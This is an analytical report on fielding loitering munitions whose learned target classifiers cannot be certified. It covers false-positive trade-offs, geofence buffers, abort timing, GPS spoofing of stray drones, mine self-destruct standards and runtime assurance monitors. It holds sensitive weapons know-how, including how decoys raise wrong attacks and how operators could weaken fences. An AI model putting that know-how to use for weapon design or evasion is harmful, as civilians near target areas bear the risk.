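# Limiting a weapon with an uncertified target classifier by area, time and target class

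## What does it mean to contain a target classifier instead of certifying it?

A loitering munition is a small uncrewed aircraft that carries a warhead, circles over an area in search of a target and destroys the target by flying into it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), calls it a cross between a missile and a drone. With many models, an operator picks the target from a video feed. Others can pick it themselves. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) points out that anti-radar, anti-tank and anti-ship missiles already do this within parameters that designers or operators set in advance. Weapons that choose their own targets have mostly searched for something simple, such as the radio signature of one type of radar. A newer approach is to leave the choice to software trained on images to recognize targets.

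The V2U, a Russian loitering munition, may be an early case. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) cites a Ukrainian military intelligence report that the V2U can use AI to navigate and strike. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that Russia has likely used a fully autonomous system in combat and keeps refining it despite civilian casualties. The evidence comes from Ukrainian analysts, who found no parts for receiving an operator's commands in the V2U drones they examined.

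In an invented but ordinary case, a force launches one loitering munition with one warhead against a mobile air-defence radar, which it believes is somewhere in a stretch of farmland. The radar's crew can switch it off, so the munition uses a camera to search for the vehicle itself. Many such radars are mounted on truck chassis, and civilian trucks cross the same farmland. Nobody will confirm the target before the munition dives.

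### The two errors

The target classifier is the software that decides from sensor data whether an object is of a kind the weapon may attack. It is part of automatic target recognition, which the textbook chapter *Definitions and Performance Measures* describes as the unaided processing of sensor data to locate and classify targets. Older systems compared the image with a stored template. A learned classifier instead uses internal numbers that an algorithm adjusted during training on labelled example pictures until the classifier's outputs matched the labels. Both designs compute a score for each object and compare it with a threshold to decide yes or no.

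Not every object matters here. A pond will rarely pass for a radar vehicle. Jacques (2002), in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, reserves the term "false target" for things that could fool the recognition software, for instance because they have a similar size or shape. In the farmland these are above all the trucks. Each encounter then has one of four outcomes:

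| | The object is the radar vehicle | The object is a false target, such as a civilian truck |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier reports a target** | Correct attack | Wrong attack |
| **Classifier reports no target** | Missed target; the search goes on | Correct rejection; the search goes on |

The false-positive rate is the probability that the classifier will mistake a false target it encounters for a real one. It is calculated from the right-hand column alone. A manufacturer who shows that the software finds 95 of 100 radar vehicles has not shown how often it mistakes a truck for one.

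A threshold that catches more radars also mistakes more trucks for radars. Kish, Jacques and Pachter (2005), in *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, calculated this trade-off for a case much like this one, in which a munition that can attack only once searches for one target and would meet 25 false targets on average if it flew its whole route. With the threshold that gives the best chance of hitting the target, the classifier recognises the target in 72 percent of encounters and, by their formula, mistakes a false target for the real one about 2.5 percent of the time. Over a whole flight, this produces a 54 percent chance of a correct attack and a 32 percent chance of a wrong one. Limiting the chance of a wrong attack to 20 percent requires a stricter threshold, which lowers the chance of a correct attack to 48 percent.

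This trade gives up fairly little, and a planner might well accept it. But Kish and colleagues could calculate it only because they assumed a known curve linking the two errors. Without knowing the curve, a planner can still raise the threshold and expect fewer wrong attacks, but cannot say how many fewer or how many will remain.

### What certification would have to show

Certifying a classifier means, roughly, vouching that its false-positive rate does not exceed a stated limit under stated conditions, and that the evidence supports this with a stated level of confidence. An uncertified classifier may be excellent, but nobody has shown, to the standard required for approval, that it meets such a limit in the conditions of use.

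Militaries approve weapons by their own procedures, but civil aviation has argued most openly about what it would take to approve a learned component. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), written for a group from the aerospace, rail and car industries that also included the French defence procurement agency, describes three properties on which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has tried to base all certification. Intent requires that the stated functions are correct and complete with respect to the behaviour people want. Correctness requires that the product carries out those functions under foreseeable conditions. Innocuity requires that anything else in the product has no unacceptable effect on safety.

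A learned classifier has trouble with intent because its target is hard to define in terms a camera can measure. Delseny and colleagues use the word "pedestrian" as an example. The dictionary defines it as a person going on foot, which leaves out people in wheelchairs. "Person" includes them but leads to "human", and the chain of definitions never ends in something a camera can measure. "Air-defence radar vehicle" is narrower, but it has the same problem once the crew folds the antenna and throws a net over the vehicle. In practice, the training pictures partly serve as the specification, so a gap in the pictures becomes a gap in the requirements that no reviewer can find by reading the written specification.

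The usual methods of verification are less effective for a target classifier because there are no written rules to check the software against. Testers of ordinary flight software check, among other things, whether their tests have exercised every part of the code. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) observes that a single test case can reach 100 percent coverage of a neural network, because every input exercises practically all of it. Full coverage is therefore worthless as evidence that the network has been tested thoroughly.

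The remaining option is statistical testing. If a classifier correctly rejected all 299 false targets in a test, the tester could state with 95 percent confidence that its false-positive rate is below 1 percent. An army could run a test of that size. But the calculation holds only if the 299 objects are a fair sample of those the weapon will meet, and Delseny and colleagues note that nobody can demonstrate that a sample is representative when the distribution it came from is unknown. In war the distribution is unknown, and the enemy has a strong reason to change it.

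Experiments from the Dutch research organisation TNO illustrate how much a classifier's measured accuracy can depend on the test sample. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) ran one classifier on military vehicles cut from three videos of the war in Ukraine. It labelled 81 percent correctly in the first video, 45 percent in the second and 88 percent in the third. The model was general-purpose and had no special training for the task, so these percentages are a poor guide to how a purpose-built seeker would perform. The variation between videos is more informative, because a tester with only the first and third would have promised better than 80 percent.

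In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 360 pictures of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage. On a scale to 100 that rewards both the right label and the right location, it scored 86.6 on vehicles like those it had learned from and 56.8 on camouflaged ones, although the vehicles generally remained clearly visible. Adding artificial pictures of camouflage to the training set raised the second score to 69.9, so engineers can partly close a gap once they know of it. They would still need training pictures if they bought a stronger general model. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested eight families of public detectors on new military footage. The best came close to an average precision of 30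 percent, even though the only labels were "person" and "vehicle".

The test record covers only the kinds of variation that somebody thought to test. It doesn't show how the classifier would respond to objects nobody foresaw, such as a farm machine with a raised boom. The ICRC adds that testers cannot know what share of the possible cases they have covered.

Civil regulators have not solved the problem either. EUROCAE, the European body that writes standards for aviation equipment, still lists the first standard for machine learning in aircraft as a draft on its *WG-114* page, due on 31 December 2026. Aviation grades functions from A to E by how severe their failure would be, with A the most severe, and Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the first edition will cover only levels C and D. If the same scale were applied to weapons, a function whose failure kills a truck driver would hardly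 rank as low as C.

### Limits in place of proof

Containment leaves the classifier unchanged. It assumes that the software will make mistakes at an unknown rate, and restricts the weapon's ability to act on them by limiting the area, time, target class and number of attacks. Within these envelope limits, the weapon may act without a further human decision.

For the radar hunt, a planner would begin by drawing an engagement area on the map, within which the munition may attack. A geofence enforces this limit by comparing the weapon's estimated position with the stored boundary and acting when the weapon nears or crosses it. The time window sets when the munition may no longer attack, and the planner might end it before the morning's deliveries begin. The target-class limit lists the kinds of object the weapon may attack, in this case only one. A munition with one warhead can attack only once,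 but a weapon carrying several munitions would need a counter to limit the number of attacks.

These limits are backed by abort logic, the rules and mechanisms that stop an attack and bring the weapon to a safe end state. For example, the munition might break off its dive, fly to an empty field and disarm itself. Engineers call the general form of this arrangement a runtime monitor, a simpler, trusted function that checks an untrusted one and overrides it when there is a risk of breaking a stated limit.

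Containment is attractive because it moves the burden of proof from the classifier, which is hard to specify, to parts that are easier to specify. A programmer can write down in a sentence what a geofence or a timer must do, and a tester can check it against that sentence. Nobody can do that for "looks like a radar vehicle". The list of target classes is the exception, because the classifier itself applies the list.

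Limits are also useful around a classifier of proven quality. The ICRC distinguishes reliability, meaning how consistently a weapon works as intended, from the predictability of its consequences. An anti-personnel mine may go off every time something of the right weight steps on it, but the person who lays it doesn't know who that will be. Similarly, the user of a munition that never misidentifies a radar still doesn't know which radar it will strike, when, or who will be nearby. The ICRC considers such consequences easier to foresee when the weapon's task, area and duration are limited, and US policy also calls for engagements within a set time and area.

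Existing weapons operate under such bounds, but they are an imperfect precedent. The ICRC cites a survey that found 49 weapon systems able to select and attack targets without human intervention. Most use relatively simple sensors and software and operate at sea or around military bases, where civilians are few. A person supervises almost all of these systems in real time. The munition over the farmland, by contrast, uses a learned classifier and operates above trucks without a supervisor.

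What the limits can change becomes clearer if one splits the risk into factors. As a rough guide:

expected harm ≈ N × p × h

Here N is the number of false targets the weapon can expect to meet, p is the false-positive rate, and h is the harm from one wrong attack. The first two factors follow Jacques, who multiplies the density of false targets by the chance of error at each. He notes that the rate of wrong attacks will be far lower for a munition searching for a Scud missile launcher in the desert than for one searching for a command van around a highway intersection. The sensor and its software may be the same in both places. When N × p is large, it overstates the chance of a wrong attack by a weapon with one warhead, because the first attack ends the mission and may fall on the real target. In the example from Kish and colleagues, N × p is 0.64, twice the actual chance of a wrong attack.

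Better training lowers p, and certification shows how low it is. A smaller area and a shorter window mainly reduce N. A lighter warhead and a rule against attacks near houses lower h, and a cap on attacks limits how often the weapon can repeat a misjudgement. Halving N halves the product whatever p is, but a planner who doesn't know p still doesn't know the size of the product. The planner can do without p only if N is so small that even a classifier that attacked every truck it saw would cause a tolerable number of wrong attacks, and then somebody has to prove how few trucks there are.

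Limits on area and time can also help indirectly, by narrowing the range of conditions over which somebody would have to establish the classifier's error rate. Light, weather and traffic vary much less within a few square kilometres of farmland on one dry morning than across a whole theatre of war, though the error rate under those narrower conditions is still unknown.

A certificate would have covered intent, correctness and innocuity together. The case for containment depends on which of these claims the limits on area, time and target class can replace, and which someone must still establish about the classifier itself.

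## How do area limits, time limits and aborts work, and what makes them fail?

Before launching the munition over the farmland, the planner loads it with a mission file. The file holds the corners of the engagement area, the start and end of the time window, the one permitted target class, the number of attacks and at least one empty place where the munition can come down if it finds no radar. In flight, the limits depend on onboard checks, each of which relies on something that can fail.

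| Moment | Check | What the check needs |
|---|---|---|
| Entry to the engagement area | Is the munition inside, so that the warhead may arm? | A correct position and a fuze that can return to safe |
| Search | Is the munition about to cross the boundary? | A correct position, correct boundary coordinates and room to turn |
| Search | Is there time left for a whole attack? | A clock that needs no outside signal |
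| Before an attack | Does the allowance still cover this attack? | A count that survives a power failure |
| Just before the dive | Is the object of the listed class, and is it inside the area? | The classifier's report and an estimate of the object's own position |
| Dive | Is there a reason to abort? | Height, time and, if a person is to decide, a data link |
| After an abort, or when the window closes | Which end state suits the situation? | A working fuze, or enough power and a correct position to reach the safe place |

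The warhead stays unarmed on the flight out so that a crash should not set it off. It arms when the estimated position falls inside the boundary, so a false position could arm it outside the area. A designer can guard against this by adding a condition independent of position, such as a minimum flight time. The fuze should also return to its safe state if the munition leaves the area, which rules out mechanisms that arm irreversibly.

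During the search, the geofence must check many times a second whether the munition is inside the line and whether it is about to cross. In *SAFEGUARD*, Young, Dill and colleagues describe a geofence that NASA developed for small civil drones. It is independent of the autopilot and uses two geometrical methods to determine whether the drone is inside a polygon. The drone must never cross the outermost line, the hard boundary. A terminate boundary is set inside it, at the furthest distance the drone could travel after a shutdown begins. A warning boundary further in gives the autopilot or the pilot a chance to turn back. If the drone crosses the terminate boundary, the system treats it as out of control and can trigger a separate mechanism that cuts the motors or opens a parachute.

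The clock check has to cover the whole attack. If the window closes at 06:30 and a dive lasts 10 seconds, the last dive must begin by 06:29:50. The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) similarly requires confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within the intended time and area, and that it will otherwise terminate the engagement or obtain further input from the operator. The clock should also run without satellite signals. Many devices take both time and position from the same satellites, so one jammer could disable both the time and area limits. An ordinary quartz clock drifts by well under a second in an hour, which is accurate enough here.

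On an aircraft that carries several munitions, the attack counter should advance at each release. If it advanced only after a confirmed hit, an aircraft that kept missing could keep attacking. The counter also has to keep its value through a restart, or a brief loss of power would restore the full allowance of attacks.

The check just before the dive is easy to get wrong because the munition and its target are in different places. A 700 m dive at 45 degrees covers about 500 m of ground, so a munition well inside the fence could strike a truck well outside it, and a geofence that checks only the munition's own position would not register the violation until too late. The munition therefore has to estimate the target's position from its own position, its height and its camera angle. This estimate is less certain than the munition's own position. At a distance of 700 m, an error of two degrees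 in the camera's downward angle shifts the estimate by about 35 m along the ground.

### The room a geofence needs

A fixed-wing munition cannot stop at a boundary, so it needs a buffer, which is the distance before the boundary at which it must start turning. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, bases a civil drone's margins on errors in navigating, holding the path and defining it, and on the time needed to react and complete the recovery manoeuvre. The UK Civil Aviation Authority adds that a fixed-wing aircraft's turn radius may partly determine the margin.

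As an illustration, suppose the munition flies at 50 m/s and its estimated position can be wrong by 30 m. Half a second passes between reaching the line and starting the turn, and the turn radius is 150 m. A munition heading straight for the boundary moves forward by one full radius before it is flying parallel to the line. The buffer is then:

30 m + (0.5 s × 50 m/s) + 150 m = 205 m

The planner has to move each side of the area inward by this margin. With a margin of 205 m, a square of 1 km by 1 km shrinks to 590 m by 590 m, so the munition can fly its search in only about 35 percent of the square.

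Most of the buffer comes from the turn. A better receiver, with an error of 5 m, would raise the usable share only to 41 percent. To keep its turn radius within 150 m at this speed, the munition has to bank at about 60 degrees, and its wings have to carry twice its weight. At 45 degrees, the radius grows to about 255 m and the usable share falls to 14 percent, and at 30 degrees the share is close to zero.

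The buffer takes up a larger share of a small area. The same 205 m buffer leaves 63 percent of a square with 2 km sides, but only 3 percent of one with 500 m sides. A planner who wants a very small area to keep trucks out of it therefore needs a slower or more agile munition. The munition's camera can still see into the buffer, and the rules could allow a dive at a radar there. But if the munition broke off the dive near the edge, it would need the same room to turn.

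Shutting down the motor needs a different margin. The simplest rule in EASA's method, the one-to-one rule, extends the danger zone on the ground as far sideways as the drone is high. By this rule, a munition that shut down its motor at a height of 500 m, 205 m inside the fence, could land almost 300 m outside it.

### The time an abort needs

Suppose, again as an illustration, that a person watches the video and can call off the attack. The munition starts its dive 700 m from the target and flies at 70 m/s, so the dive lasts 10 seconds. The picture and the command together spend 2 seconds on the data link. The person needs 5 seconds to recognise that the vehicle is a truck and to press the button. That leaves:

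10 s − 2 s − 5 s = 3 s

The command arrives when the munition is 210 m from the truck and still has to pull out of its dive. In a 45-degree dive, it is then about 150 m above the ground. With the same wings as before, and at constant speed, it needs about 130 m of height to level off, so it clears the ground by about 20 m. In a 60-degree dive, it would have about 180 m of height and need about 200 m. The abort would then arrive 3 seconds before impact, too late to save the truck unless the munition could also disarm or destroy itself.

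*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) analyses a proposed US Air Force test flight in which a neural network would fly an aircraft inside a geofence. The paper notes that an aircraft can be within every limit and still be certain to break one a moment later, because no control input can turn it in time. A munition's abort logic must therefore take into account where the munition can still go as well as where it is.

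Hobbs and colleagues use a method that also sorts the ways a command can be unsafe, and these fit an abort well. The command may never come, come too late, or stop too soon, as when the munition ends its pull-up before it is level. It may also come in the wrong context, such as a self-destruct command that takes effect above a village, so more aborts are not automatically safer.

The 5 seconds assume that a person is already watching this munition and no other. Starting the dive from further away would give the person more time, but the classifier would then have to identify the vehicle from a smaller image. Asking the person before the dive works better, since a circling munition can wait. But for the farmland the planner chose a munition that attacks without human confirmation, and requiring confirmation would remove part of its appeal.

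Without a link, the munition can still abort if the predicted impact point drifts outside the area or the time window is about to close. It cannot reliably abort when it has mistaken a truck for a radar, because the only thing on board that can tell them apart is the classifier that made the mistake.

### Where the munition ends up

Unlike a car with a fault, which can often pull over and stop, a munition in the air has to come down somewhere with its explosive, so some risk remains however its flight ends.

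Self-destruction in the air removes most of the explosive but drops fragments on whatever lies below, and it depends on a detonator that works. Disarming lets the munition crash with its warhead in a safe state. Somebody then has to find and clear the warhead, and an enemy who gets there first can study the classifier. Ditching at a safe point puts the wreck where the planner wants it, provided the munition can navigate there and the place is still empty. The trip also uses battery power that could have gone to the search. A safe point 5 km away takes 100 seconds to reach at 50 m/s.

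The best way to abort depends on what went wrong. If the time limit expires and a working munition has found no radar, ditching at a safe point is usually best. If the munition's position estimate may be wrong, ditching is the worst option, because the munition would use that same estimate to steer to the safe point. It would do better to disarm at once or, over uninhabited land, to destroy itself. The mission file therefore needs a separate instruction for each kind of fault, written before launch.

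Designers also have to decide whether an abort is final. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish monitors that hand control back as soon as the danger passes from latched ones, which keep control until a stated condition is met. If a disturbed receiver places a munition outside the fence, then inside, then outside again, an unlatched monitor could disarm it, rearm it and disarm it again. A latched abort avoids this but can waste a working munition because of one bad reading.

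### Jammed or false satellite navigation

Jamming covers satellite signals with noise. The receiver usually stops reporting a position, which the abort logic can detect. Spoofing imitates the signals with false ones, so the receiver can go on reporting a plausible position inside the fence while the munition is far outside.

Strike drones have left their planned routes near Russia's north-western border many times, and interference is the leading explanation. *The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones* (2026), by the Polish state think tank OSW, dates the first entry of a Ukrainian drone into Estonian territory to August 2025. Russian drones, probably bound for Ukraine, had entered Lithuanian airspace twice in July 2025, one of them with an explosive payload. On 23 March 2026, a Ukrainian drone crashed in Lithuania during an attack on the Russian oil terminal at Primorsk.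 Two days later, Ukraine sent about 100 drones against the port of Ust-Luga, according to Estonian data cited by OSW, and that day Ukrainian drones came down in Latvia and on the chimney of the Auvere power plant in Estonia. OSW attributes the March 2026 crashes to electronic warfare, but does not attribute the 2025 incidents to it.

On 29 March, two drones crashed in southern Finland near Kouvola, about 100 km from the Russian border. Ukraine apologised and named Russian electronic warfare as the most likely cause, according to *Finnish police say stray Ukrainian drone carried warhead* (Inayatullah, DW, 2026). SpaceWar reported that Finland's prime minister, Petteri Orpo, also raised the possibility of Russian jamming.

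On 18 October, a drone crashed in northern Lithuania and damaged a moving car, but the person inside was unharmed. The Ukrainian foreign ministry again suggested that Russian electronic warfare may have diverted the drone (Daily Baltic, *Ukraine apologises after drone crashes in Lithuania*, 2026). On the night before 11 November, at least four drones crossed into Baltic airspace while Ukraine was attacking targets in north-western Russia. One of the resulting alerts covered Kaunas, a city of about 300,000 people (Sytas and Golubkova, *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*, 2026).

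Estonia's defence minister, Martin Herem, has since said that Ukrainian drones entered Estonian airspace 39 times. The entries fell on 12 days, and six drones came down on Estonian territory, according to Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026). The share of drones that strayed into Estonia is a poor estimate of how often navigation failed. It looks small because thousands of drones attacked targets in Russia near Estonia over the same period, but Estonian radars detect objects below 100 m only intermittently, and the count excludes drones that strayed over Russia.

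The causes are likely but not proven. Herem lists human or technical errors in setting the route as well as electronic and physical interference, and he had no confirmed explanation for one of the 11 November drones. Ukraine has an obvious interest in blaming Russia. *Baltic Drone incidents and Russian Narratives*, from the German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, also calls disruption the most plausible cause in most cases, but describes claims that Russia systematically takes over drones and steers them into NATO territory as probably exaggerated. These were long-range drones sent against distant sites such as oil ports, so their flights are evidence about navigation under interference but do not test any particular geofence.

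The calculation above allowed 30 m for position error, but a buffer that size is little help when drones are landing in the wrong country. The remedy is a second source of position with different weaknesses. Young and colleagues concluded the same for civil drones, because buildings, terrain and jamming can all disturb satellite signals. Their test system added a network of small transmitters on the ground. An army could set up such a network around its own base, but it could hardly do so across farmland that the enemy holds.

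Inertial sensors, which track acceleration and rotation, need no outside signal, but their errors build up. Suppose the position error grows by 1 m every second after the munition loses the satellite signal. After one minute, the buffer in the 1 km square has grown from 205 m to 265 m, and the usable share has fallen from 35 to 22 percent. In just under five minutes, the buffers from opposite sides meet, leaving no usable area. Abort logic that widened the buffer as the position became less certain would then end the mission, even if the munition were exactly where it should be.

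Matching the camera's view to stored pictures of the ground can correct this drift. But if a learned model does the matching, the geofence itself depends on software that is hard to certify, and containment loses some of the benefit of relying on simple parts. The V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence believes can use AI to navigate, may already have this problem.

A time limit is a cruder way to restrict where a munition can go, but it still works under jamming. In still air, a munition that flies for 20 minutes at 50 m/s cannot end up more than 60 km from its launch point. That is far too loose to protect people in the next village, but it would prevent the longest stray flights.

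Civil regulators assume that a fence may fail and consider who lives beyond it. CAA Norway's *Containment Calculation* draws an adjacent area as wide as the distance the drone can fly in three minutes at top speed, with a minimum of 5 km and a maximum of 35 km. It accounts for the average population density there and for nearby outdoor gatherings. For a drone with a top speed of 50 m/s, the area would be 9 km wide. Around the 1 km square in the farmland, this adds roughly 290 square kilometres where a planner would need to know something about the people on the ground.

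### Wrong coordinates

A geofence that works as designed will still confine a munition to the wrong area if its coordinates are wrong. An error of 0.01 degrees of latitude moves a boundary by about 1.1 km, enough to shift a 1 km square entirely off the intended area. The munition would then arm, search and attack in the neighbouring square without breaking any limit in its mission file.

Young and colleagues consider the boundary polygons the loaded data most vulnerable to error. They borrow quality standards from airliner navigation databases, which call for evidence that the data are accurate, complete and current, and that an auditor can trace every change to its origin. They also used formal methods (mathematical proof) to verify the software that detects a boundary crossing, and found awkward shapes that could have caused problems. The proof covers only the calculation, so someone could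 still enter the boundary of the wrong area.

A second person can independently read the area's corners off the map and enter them, and the software can reject the file if the two versions differ. It can also reject an area that is unusually large, far from the launch point or overlapping a village on a stored list. These checks take minutes, during which a mobile radar can pack up and leave. They fail if both people work from the same mistaken intelligence report.

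### Lost data link

When the link fails, the operator can no longer stop an attack, and the munition has to follow an instruction in the mission file to either abort or continue. If it aborts, anyone who can jam the link can stop every attack. If it continues, the operator can stop an attack only until the enemy jams the link.

The US directive requires a weapon to terminate an engagement if it cannot complete it within the intended limits and cannot reach its operator. A munition that loses its link while still inside its area and time window could continue.

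Militaries want munitions that choose their own targets partly because links are unreliable near the front, so a human abort is least dependable where such a munition is most useful. A planner can compromise, for example by allowing attacks without a link only in areas with hardly any civilian traffic and ending the mission if the link is lost anywhere else. This protects the truck drivers but wastes more munitions, and it requires somebody to know where the traffic is.

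### Self-destruction that does not work

Rules on mines provide the clearest numerical standard for a weapon that must destroy or disable itself. The United Nations' *Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, distinguishes self-destruction, in which an automatic device destroys the mine, from self-deactivation, in which the mine becomes inoperable because an essential component, such as a battery, is permanently exhausted.

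The protocol's Technical Annex sets failure limits for anti-personnel mines delivered by artillery, missiles or aircraft. No more than 10 percent of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up self-deactivation mechanism, and with both mechanisms combined, no more than one in a thousand activated mines may still function as a mine after 120 days.

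If the two mechanisms fail independently, their failure rates multiply:

0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001

A self-destruct device that just meets the 10 percent limit therefore needs a back-up that fails no more than 1 percent of the time. Because the two failure rates multiply, the standard is also easier to test. At 95 percent confidence, 29 trials without a failure show a failure rate below 10 percent, and 299 show a rate below 1 percent. Showing a combined rate below one in a thousand directly would take almost 3,000. A manufacturer can also draw test samples from its own production line, whereas nobody can draw a representative sample of the trucks that will cross a battlefield.

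Multiplying the failure probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. A shared cause can make it less likely that both mechanisms fail. If the battery dies early, for instance, the self-destruct device may not fire, but the mine stops working too. A shared cause can also make a double failure more likely, as when a manufacturing fault disables the device and lets the battery last longer than planned. The engineer has to look for such links in the design, because a few hundred separate trials of each mechanism would not reveal them.

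None of these figures legally applies to loitering munitions. Even for mines that target vehicles, the protocol sets no percentages and requires effective self-destruction or self-neutralization, with a back-up, only "to the extent feasible". An army could still fit a loitering munition with a self-destruct device and, as a back-up, a fuze that cannot fire once its battery is empty. The battery would have to run down soon after the time window closes, because a back-up that takes 120 days would do little to protect someone who finds the wreck the same day. The extra parts add weight and cost, and a deactivated warhead still contains explosive.

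Finnish police identified one of the drones that crashed near Kouvola as a Ukrainian AN196 with an unexploded warhead and destroyed it in a controlled detonation. AFP's *Drone, unexploded warhead crash in Finland* (2026) describes a similar find two weeks later in a forest at Iitti. An unexploded warhead may mean that a safety device worked or that a fuze failed, and police at the scene cannot assume that the safety device worked.

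### People who enter after launch

The planner knows who and what was on the farmland only as of the last observation. A driver can enter the area a minute later, and neither the geofence nor the timer will detect it. Such arrivals increase the number of false targets, so a longer time window raises the risk even if the area stays the same.

The mines protocol addresses this problem by keeping people out. Anti-personnel mines without the required self-destruction and self-deactivation features must lie inside a marked perimeter that is protected by fencing or other means and monitored by military personnel. Soldiers may go without this perimeter for up to 72 hours when they use certain above-ground mines that throw fragments in an arc of less than 90 degrees, but only if the mines are close to their own unit and they watch the area the whole time to keep civilians out.

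Enemy-held farmland has no fence or sentry to keep vehicles out. A second drone could watch the roads and call off the attack if a truck turns in, but this requires another aircraft and a working link, and the drone may warn the radar crew. Shortening the time window requires less equipment and reduces the number of possible arrivals, but it doesn't detect any of them and gives the munition less time to find the radar.

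### Operators who widen the limits

After a few missions that ended with an abort at the fence, operators would be tempted to enlarge the area. Lengthening the sides of the square from 1 km to 1.5 km increases its total area to 2.25 times the original. Because the buffer stays the same width, the part in which the munition can fly its search grows more, to 3.4 times the original, but the added ground may contain a road that nobody has assessed.

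An operator can also weaken a fence without changing its boundary. In the NASA design, the operator loads the boundary along with figures for how the drone flies. If a munition worked similarly, an operator who entered a tighter turn than the munition can fly would shrink the buffer and enlarge the area it could search, while the map still showed the approved square.

Under the US directive, a modified weapon needs a new senior review if its intended environment, target set or certain other features differ so much that they fall outside the earlier approval. A change from farmland to a town would trigger a review, but repeated 500 m extensions across farmland might well not. A firmer remedy is for the manufacturer to store a maximum area size in the munition that a field unit cannot change, and for every limit that operators set to be logged. This reduces flexibility. If the radar moves 300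 m beyond the maximum, the munition cannot attack it, and the unit will ask for a larger maximum in the next version.

### Decoys inside a known area

An enemy who works out where the munitions will search can put decoy radars there, and a small area takes only a few to fill. Decoys can also sharply raise the expected number of wrong attacks, N × p. In the example from Kish and colleagues, N × p was 0.64, and two decoys that each fool the classifier half the time would add 1.0.

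A weapon that strikes a decoy beside a farmhouse could kill a family while staying within its area, its time window and its limit of one attack. If the decoy is isolated, the strike wastes a munition but may hurt nobody. The US directive requires testing to provide confidence that weapons will work against adversaries who adapt and use realistic countermeasures. For a classifier, these countermeasures include decoys that its developers have never seen.

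Planners can change the area and the hour from one mission to the next to give the enemy less warning, but each new area needs a fresh assessment of its traffic and buildings. They can also require a second kind of evidence, such as a radar signal from the same spot as the vehicle in the picture. A cheap decoy with no transmitter would fail that test, but so would a real radar whose crew had switched off its transmitter, which is the case the planner sent a munition with a camera to handle.

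## When does engineering practice accept an unproven component inside a trusted monitor?

Aviation engineers sometimes let a component they cannot certify control an aircraft, provided that a runtime monitor can take over in time. This practice, called runtime assurance, is the closest precedent in established engineering for fielding an uncertified classifier within limits.

The best-known success of run time assurance is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which takes over when a pilot is about to fly into the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student F-16 pilot who passed out in a hard turn over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under 10 seconds, while an instructor in another aircraft radioed three times to recover. During the third call, the system rolled the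 wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The system needed the aircraft's position and motion, the height of the ground, and a manoeuvre that would work, but it did not have to diagnose a blackout.

### How the parts work together

The standards organisation ASTM International has written the method down for aircraft. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), usually known by its number, F3269, describes a cycle that runs continuously in flight:

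1. The untrusted component proposes a command, such as a turn.
2. An input manager checks the data that the trusted parts will use. It rejects a compass reading above 360 degrees, for example, and compares independent measurements with each other.
3. A safety monitor works out whether the aircraft is about to leave its safe limits.
4. If it is not, a switch passes the proposed command on. If it is, the switch selects a recovery function instead.
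5. The recovery function carries out a simple manoeuvre that engineers have already shown to be safe. The monitor may hand control back afterwards.

Like NASA's drone fence, this arrangement has an inner line and an outer line. Crossing the inner line triggers the recovery, and crossing the outer line means the whole arrangement has failed.

The monitor can check the aircraft's behaviour without tracing how the untrusted component chose a command, so its guarantee holds whatever that component does. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues point out that the safety proof gets no harder as the component grows more complex, and that engineers can change the component without repeating the proof. This makes the method attractive for neural networks, which developers retrain often.

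The idea is older than its use with machine learning. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace it to the Simplex architecture, which Seto and colleagues proposed in 1998 to upgrade control software safely while it was running. Simplex pairs a high-performance controller with a simpler, well-verified one that takes over when the first has problems. Lui Sha, who applied it to aerospace in 2001, called this using simplicity to control complexity. US Air Force researchers were calling the approach run time assurance by 2013, and ASTM published the first edition of F3269 in 2017. The 2021 edition, which ASTM lists as active, includes a worked example of an autopilot based on machine learning.

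Most later work has stayed close to the original problem of preventing vehicle collisions. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes earlier monitors for self-driving cars as focused on avoiding collisions, and adds checks on whether a command would take the car into a restricted region or leave too little of its budget to finish the trip. These added checks are more like a munition's engagement area and attack counter than collision checks are.

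### The conditions for accepting the component

Four conditions run through this literature:

- A trusted part can check the limit without relying on the untrusted component.
- The check comes early enough for the fallback to work.
- The fallback leads to a state that is safe in that situation.
- The monitor, the switch and the fallback are assured to the level that the hazard demands.

F3269 combines detection and recovery in a formula for coverage. Let M be all the situations in which engineers have shown that at least one monitor detects misbehaviour, and R all those in which they have shown that at least one recovery function keeps the aircraft safe. Then:

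coverage = M ∩ R

The aircraft is covered only where both hold, and the standard forbids using the system anywhere else.

Suppose the munition over the farmland is heading straight for its fence. At 205 m from the fence, the monitor detects the danger and a turn averts it, so the situation is covered. At 100 m, the monitor still detects the danger, but a munition with a turn radius of 150 m cannot turn in time. Only a fallback such as disarming could cover that case. A dive at a truck is outside M because only the classifier could tell the truck from a radar. Better abort mechanisms would enlarge R but would still not cover the dive.

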